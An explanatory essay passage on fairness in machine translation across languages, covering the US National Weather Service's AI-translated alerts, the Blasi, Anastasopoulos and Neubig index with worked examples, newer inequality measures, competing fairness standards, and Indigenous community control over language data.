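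The five languages are Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. The agency has ten priority languages, each chosen because at least 200,000 of its speakers in the United States, and more than 35% of the total, have limited English. Six of the ten still had no translations in January 2026: Arabic, Haitian Creole, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Somali. Greek, Kannada, Ukrainian and Samoan are not on the list, but the agency has an office in American Samoa, where the need for Samoan is obvious.

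In December 2025, about a quarter of the forecast offices were taking part, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress. The National Hurricane Center has issued official AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season. The National Weather Service's *About NWS Product Translations* page still labelled the wider translation website experimental in August 2026.

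A translation takes about a minute to produce, but residents may struggle to find it. The auditors found that the translations were missing from the agency's main website and local forecast pages, MeriTalk reports. Users had to know about a separate site and work through several drop-down menus, which is hard to do when a tornado is approaching.

Alerts sent straight to mobile phones avoid that problem, but they do not use the AI translations. The Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish, using prepared templates for the Spanish. From 2028, mobile carriers will have to support templates in English and 14 other languages. The Federal Register (2025) sets out separate templates for tornado warnings, flash flood warnings, and the most dangerous emergencies of each kind.

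Templates are safer than fresh machine translations because people can check the wording in advance. They are less useful for local instructions, such as which streets to leave and which road is still open. State and local governments usually send these instructions, and from December 2019 to December 2024 they sent most of their phone alerts in English only.

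## How to measure whether translation serves languages fairly

The US National Weather Service chose its priority languages by counting speakers with limited English. A service that tried to reach as many languages as possible, however small, would choose very differently. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2022) proposed an index that shows how much it matters whether speakers or languages are counted.

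### How the index works

Each language first gets a utility, *u*, between 0 and 1. This is how well a technology performs in the language, divided by the best possible performance. A language with *n* speakers then gets the weight

*n*ᵗ ÷ (the sum of *n*ᵗ over all languages),

and the index is the sum of each language's weight multiplied by its utility. A score of 0 means that nobody benefits, and 1 means that the technology works perfectly in every language.

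With *t* = 1, every speaker counts equally, so a language with four times as many speakers gets four times the weight. With *t* = 0, every language counts equally, because any number to the power of 0 is 1. Suppose one language has 80 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and another has 20 million and a utility of 0.5.

| *t* | Weights | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.82 |
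| 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.70 |

The translations are equally good in all three rows.

The choice of *t* affects some languages more than others. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) lists speaker numbers for English and India's 22 scheduled languages. With those numbers, changing *t* from 1 to 0 lowers Hindi's share of the total weight from 44% to 4.3%, raises Santali's from 0.5% to 4.3%, and moves Kannada's only from 3.8% to 4.3%.

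### What the index showed in 2022

Blasi and colleagues collected more than 500 published translation results from evaluation campaigns and the results of over 50 other studies. At *t* = 1, the index was 0.25 for translation from English and 0.27 for translation into English. At *t* = 0, it was only about 0.005, mainly because the results covered just 101 of roughly 6,500 languages. Even perfect translation in all 101 would have scored less than 0.016.

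To get utilities, they divided BLEU scores by 70, the highest score they found, which came from translation between Serbian and Croatian. The two languages are so similar that much of the wording can stay the same. A skilled person translating English into Greek would probably score well below 70, so the utility of 0.25 does not mean that translation was a quarter as good as it could be.

BLEU also distorts comparisons between languages. In the 2026 pandemic test by Bansal and colleagues, the best systems scored 56.84 from English into Spanish and 21.49 into Bengali, which gives utilities of 0.81 and 0.31 when divided by 70. But the cascade that Du and colleagues tested scored almost as high on COMET into Bengali as into Greek, so the real gap between Spanish and Bengali may be much smaller than the gap between those utilities.

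Published results also did not reliably show which translators existed. The only Greek result was for translation into English, so the researchers could not estimate quality into Greek, although the European Commission's eTranslation already translated into Greek. Ukrainian had three studies of translation into English and one of translation from English, while German had 25 and 33. The paper gives the two languages similar numbers of speakers, 27.3 and 30.4 million, apparently leaving out people who also speak English.

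Speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, about a tenth of the world's, because of a single project. Blasi and colleagues rated the speech in most of these languages about half as good as in English. Their scale measures how closely synthetic speech matches a recording, with the worst language at 0 and the best at 1, so "half as good" means about halfway between the worst and the best. It does not show that listeners would understand half the words.

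The researchers also counted how many of the more than 60,000 papers in an archive mentioned each language. The economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers better than the number of speakers did. These economic estimates were rough. For example, the researchers assigned speakers of Nahuatl, an Indigenous language, 1.3% of Mexico's GDP because they make up 1.3% of its population, although they are probably poorer than average. Papers that covered more languages did not get more citations, so academics had little professional reason to add languages.

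### Newer measures

Nobody seems to have recalculated the translation index with results from 2025 or 2026, and an earlier follow-up shows how easily missing results can distort such an update. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used results that researchers submitted to a public leaderboard. Its translation score at *t* = 1 was 0.0485, about a fifth of the 2022 figure. The score was lower because the submissions covered the first languages of only 10.58% of the world's people, not because translation had got worse. Gaps like this also put Portuguese among the leaderboard's most under-served languages.

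For *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*, Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann (2025) run their own tests in up to 200 languages and update the results daily. They score translation from a language separately from translation into it. Scores for translation from a language are easier to compare across languages, because the output languages stay the same.

The headline score is less useful for judging translation because it averages translation with tasks such as maths and general knowledge. For many languages, Google's translation service translated the test questions, so a model may fail because of a bad translation. Each model is also tested on only ten items per task in each language. On ten questions, a model that would get 70% right on a full question-answering test has about a 30% chance of scoring either at most 50% or at least 90%.

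The largest recent study, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026), counts resources instead of testing quality. It covers 6,003 languages and uses yearly snapshots of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing language models and datasets. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is 0 if every language has the same amount and approaches 1 if one language has everything. For models, the coefficient was 0.910.

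Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. But these counts are better evidence of developers' effort than of what users can do. As the researchers acknowledge, another English model adds little for English speakers, and a public model may not work well. When Google added spoken translation for about 60 languages, it helped far more people than most new uploads do, but it would hardly change a count of public models.

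Their findings on what attracts development partly support the 2022 findings. Social and economic conditions helped predict the number of models for a language, even after the researchers accounted for existing data and tools. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. The number of models falls more steeply after roughly the 116th-ranked language, and nearly all the languages ranked above that point are official languages of states or international bodies.

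### Four standards of fairness

These measures disagree partly because people mean different things by fair treatment. Four standards are common:

- **Equal coverage:** a system accepts every language. Google's stated aim is close to this, in the title of Manyika (2026), *AI for everyone in every language*.
- **Equal accuracy:** a system works equally well in every language. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) gives a strict version, in which a model's loss, a measure of its error, does not vary between languages at all.
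- **Equal cost and delay:** nobody pays more or waits longer because of their language. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) measures one part of this, the number of tokens that the same sentence needs in different languages.
- **Priority to the greatest need:** developers start with the people who would suffer most without translation, much as the organisers of the TICO-19 pandemic test set did.

An example shows how these measures conflict. An app translates into language A, which has 80 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and language B, which has 20 million speakers and a utility of 0.5. It does not support language C, which has 1 million speakers. The developers can make only one improvement. A higher index is better, and a lower Gini coefficient means more equal accuracy.

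| Improvement | Index, *t* = 1 | Index, *t* = 0 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| A rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| B rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| C rises from 0 to 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Counting speakers favours A, while equal coverage and equal accuracy both favour C. The table does not measure delay, so its numbers would stay the same even if translations into B arrived ten seconds late.

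Need is harder to judge. If C's speakers are refugees who know no other language, they have the strongest claim, but a machine translation system with a utility of 0.2 could mislead them about a medicine. Paying for interpreters might help them more than any of the three improvements.

An app can also achieve equal accuracy by making its better translations worse. If the app supported only A and B, lowering A's accuracy to B's level would reduce the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0, although nobody would be better off.

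Researchers have measured similar conflicts outside translation. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) compared ways of getting a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. One method scored higher than another on both versions of the index (0.598 against 0.561 at *t* = 1, and 0.578 against 0.563 at *t* = 0), but its performance was less equal across languages, with a Gini coefficient of 0.049 against 0.032.

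*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that act on a user's request only when they are confident enough. With thresholds that kept errors at about 5%, the systems handled 17 to 19 percentage points more of the requests in English than in the average other language, though they were about equally accurate on the requests they accepted. Claude made a similar trade between coverage and accuracy in the pandemic test when it refused most of the Dinka sentences.

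In live translation, equal accuracy conflicts with equal delay. Kannada usually puts the verb at the end of the sentence, so to translate a Kannada speaker with as little delay as a Ukrainian one, a system would have to predict the verb and would sometimes get it wrong.

A minimum level of accuracy for every language would avoid the worst results of both equal coverage and equal accuracy, but developers would have to agree on the minimum. In September 2026, 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft and AI4Bharat, set a shared five-year goal, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). They want an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice".

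*Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the Gates Foundation's text of the commitment, adds that AI must work well enough for people to do what matters to them. It promises benchmarks but sets no minimum score. Until there is one, a company could count people as served simply because it lists their language as supported.

### Should large languages come first?

Producing a million sentence pairs costs about as much for a language with 80 million speakers as for one with 1 million, but the pairs can help 80 times as many people. This is a strong argument for starting with large languages, though not necessarily with Spanish, where translation is already good.

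Many widely spoken languages still have few models or web pages. Occhini and colleagues found only ten models for Nigerian Pidgin, which has about 85 million speakers, and one for Chittagonian, which has about 13 million, mostly in Bangladesh. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that web pages are scarce even for some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

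For several technologies, Blasi and colleagues calculated which languages' improvement would raise their index most. At *t* = 1, these included Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. At intermediate values, priority shifted to languages with many speakers and poor technology, such as Amharic, Bengali, Yoruba and Oromo. Near 0, it shifted to very small languages, such as Warlpiri in Australia. Song and colleagues chose 0.4 as a compromise for their ranking. Spanish probably ranks too high for translation at *t* = 1, because a maximum of 70 BLEU overstates how much it can improve.

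The main objection to putting large languages first is that their speakers often also know a well-served language. Suppose this is true of 90% of language A's 80 million speakers but only 20% of language B's 20 million. Better translation for B would then reach 16 million people who have no alternative, compared with 8 million for A.

The index does not account for this, and some ways of counting speakers make the problem worse. Khanuja and colleagues add up first-, second- and third-language speakers, which gives Hindi 691.6 million. People who speak Hindi as a second language add to its weight even though they already speak another language. The totals for all 23 languages add up to nearly 1.57 billion, more than the 1.21 billion people in India's 2011 census.

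However, the objection is not generally a reason to prioritise the smallest languages. Most speakers of North Sami, for example, also speak Norwegian, Swedish or Finnish. The people with the fewest alternatives include those who speak only Tigrinya, Oromo or Pashto, all with millions of speakers, so the number of speakers still matters when choosing among languages like these.

A second language is not always a good substitute for a person's first. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes how people who have to switch to a majority variety can feel that the technology was not designed for them. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues found that the share of people using AI was about 20% lower in low-resource language countries than expected from their economies and populations. They compared countries, so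 something other than language may explain part of the difference. Many people in these countries know English or French, but that does not seem to have closed the gap.

The best rule would therefore count the people who have no usable alternative and give extra weight to those for whom a mistake would be most serious. The National Weather Service's method comes close to doing the first. Applying the rule worldwide would require reliable figures on how well people speak their second languages, which many countries lack.

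### When a community wants control

Blasi and colleagues call the weights in their index "demand", but they calculate them from speaker numbers or give every language the same weight, without asking speakers what they want. When the weights are equal (*t* = 0), a lack of translation for Warlpiri lowers the index as much as a lack of translation for Hindi, whether or not Warlpiri speakers want it. Blasi and colleagues accept that the index cannot replace a study of what each group needs.

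Steven Bird, who works on language technology at Charles Darwin University in northern Australia, questions whether outsiders should set the goal. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), he writes that after generations of exploitation, Indigenous people often reject the idea that their languages are "data ready for the taking". Technologists who treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity may weaken the authority of the people responsible for it, and so repeat what endangered the languages.

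In *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, Bird (2022) also objects to ranking all languages on one scale from low-resource to high-resource. He distinguishes standardised languages, local languages and contact languages, which people from different communities use with one another. If patients at a remote clinic normally speak a contact language with the nurse, good speech recognition for that language could help them more than a translator for their local one.

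Māori broadcasters in New Zealand have built speech technology that they control. Te Hiku Media, a charity that belongs to five tribes in the far north, trains its models only on recordings that people contributed with full consent, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The archive holds around 1,000 hours of Māori speech, and the contributors keep ownership. The organisation's licence forbids using its tools for discrimination or surveillance.

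Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku has given two reasons for this approach. The first, from his 2022 slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, is that large technology companies did not yet care about the language. The second is ownership. The McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty* quotes him objecting to colonisers who take a language and then "turn around and sell it back to us".

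Community-controlled language tools can perform well. Cleary's 2024 slides, *Future-proofing te reo with data science*, report that Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate and outperforms those of major technology companies. But the slides also put Te Hiku's funding at $15 million, which few communities could raise. The government-funded platform Papa Reo is meant to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

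Other researchers argue that outsiders can still take part if they are accountable to the community. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) draws on interviews with researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities, and recommends paying more attention to how projects engage with people. *How can NLP Help Revitalize Endangered Languages?* (2022), a study of Cherokee, says that respect and reciprocity must come before any discussion of particular tools.

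It is not always clear who can give or refuse consent. A community's leaders may object to a translation project while some members badly want a translator at the hospital. No single body could consent for all Kannada speakers, so individual consent forms like AI4Bharat's are more realistic for them. For a small community with recognised authorities, individual forms may not be enough, because one person's recording can contain knowledge that belongs to the whole group.

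Community control can also conflict with open data. The September 2026 commitment calls for language data under open licences, but also for consent and data sovereignty. Open licences normally let anyone use the data for any purpose, including the surveillance that Te Hiku forbids. If the signatories want communities like Te Hiku's to contribute, they will probably have to accept restrictions on some of the data.

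A fairness index could leave out languages whose communities have refused translation technology, instead of scoring them as zero. In the three-language example, leaving out C would raise the index at *t* = 0 from 0.47 to 0.70 without improving any translations. Companies would therefore have an incentive to present neglect as respect for a community's wishes, so only a documented refusal should count. Occhini and colleagues similarly argue that only direct work with speakers can establish whether they want the technology.
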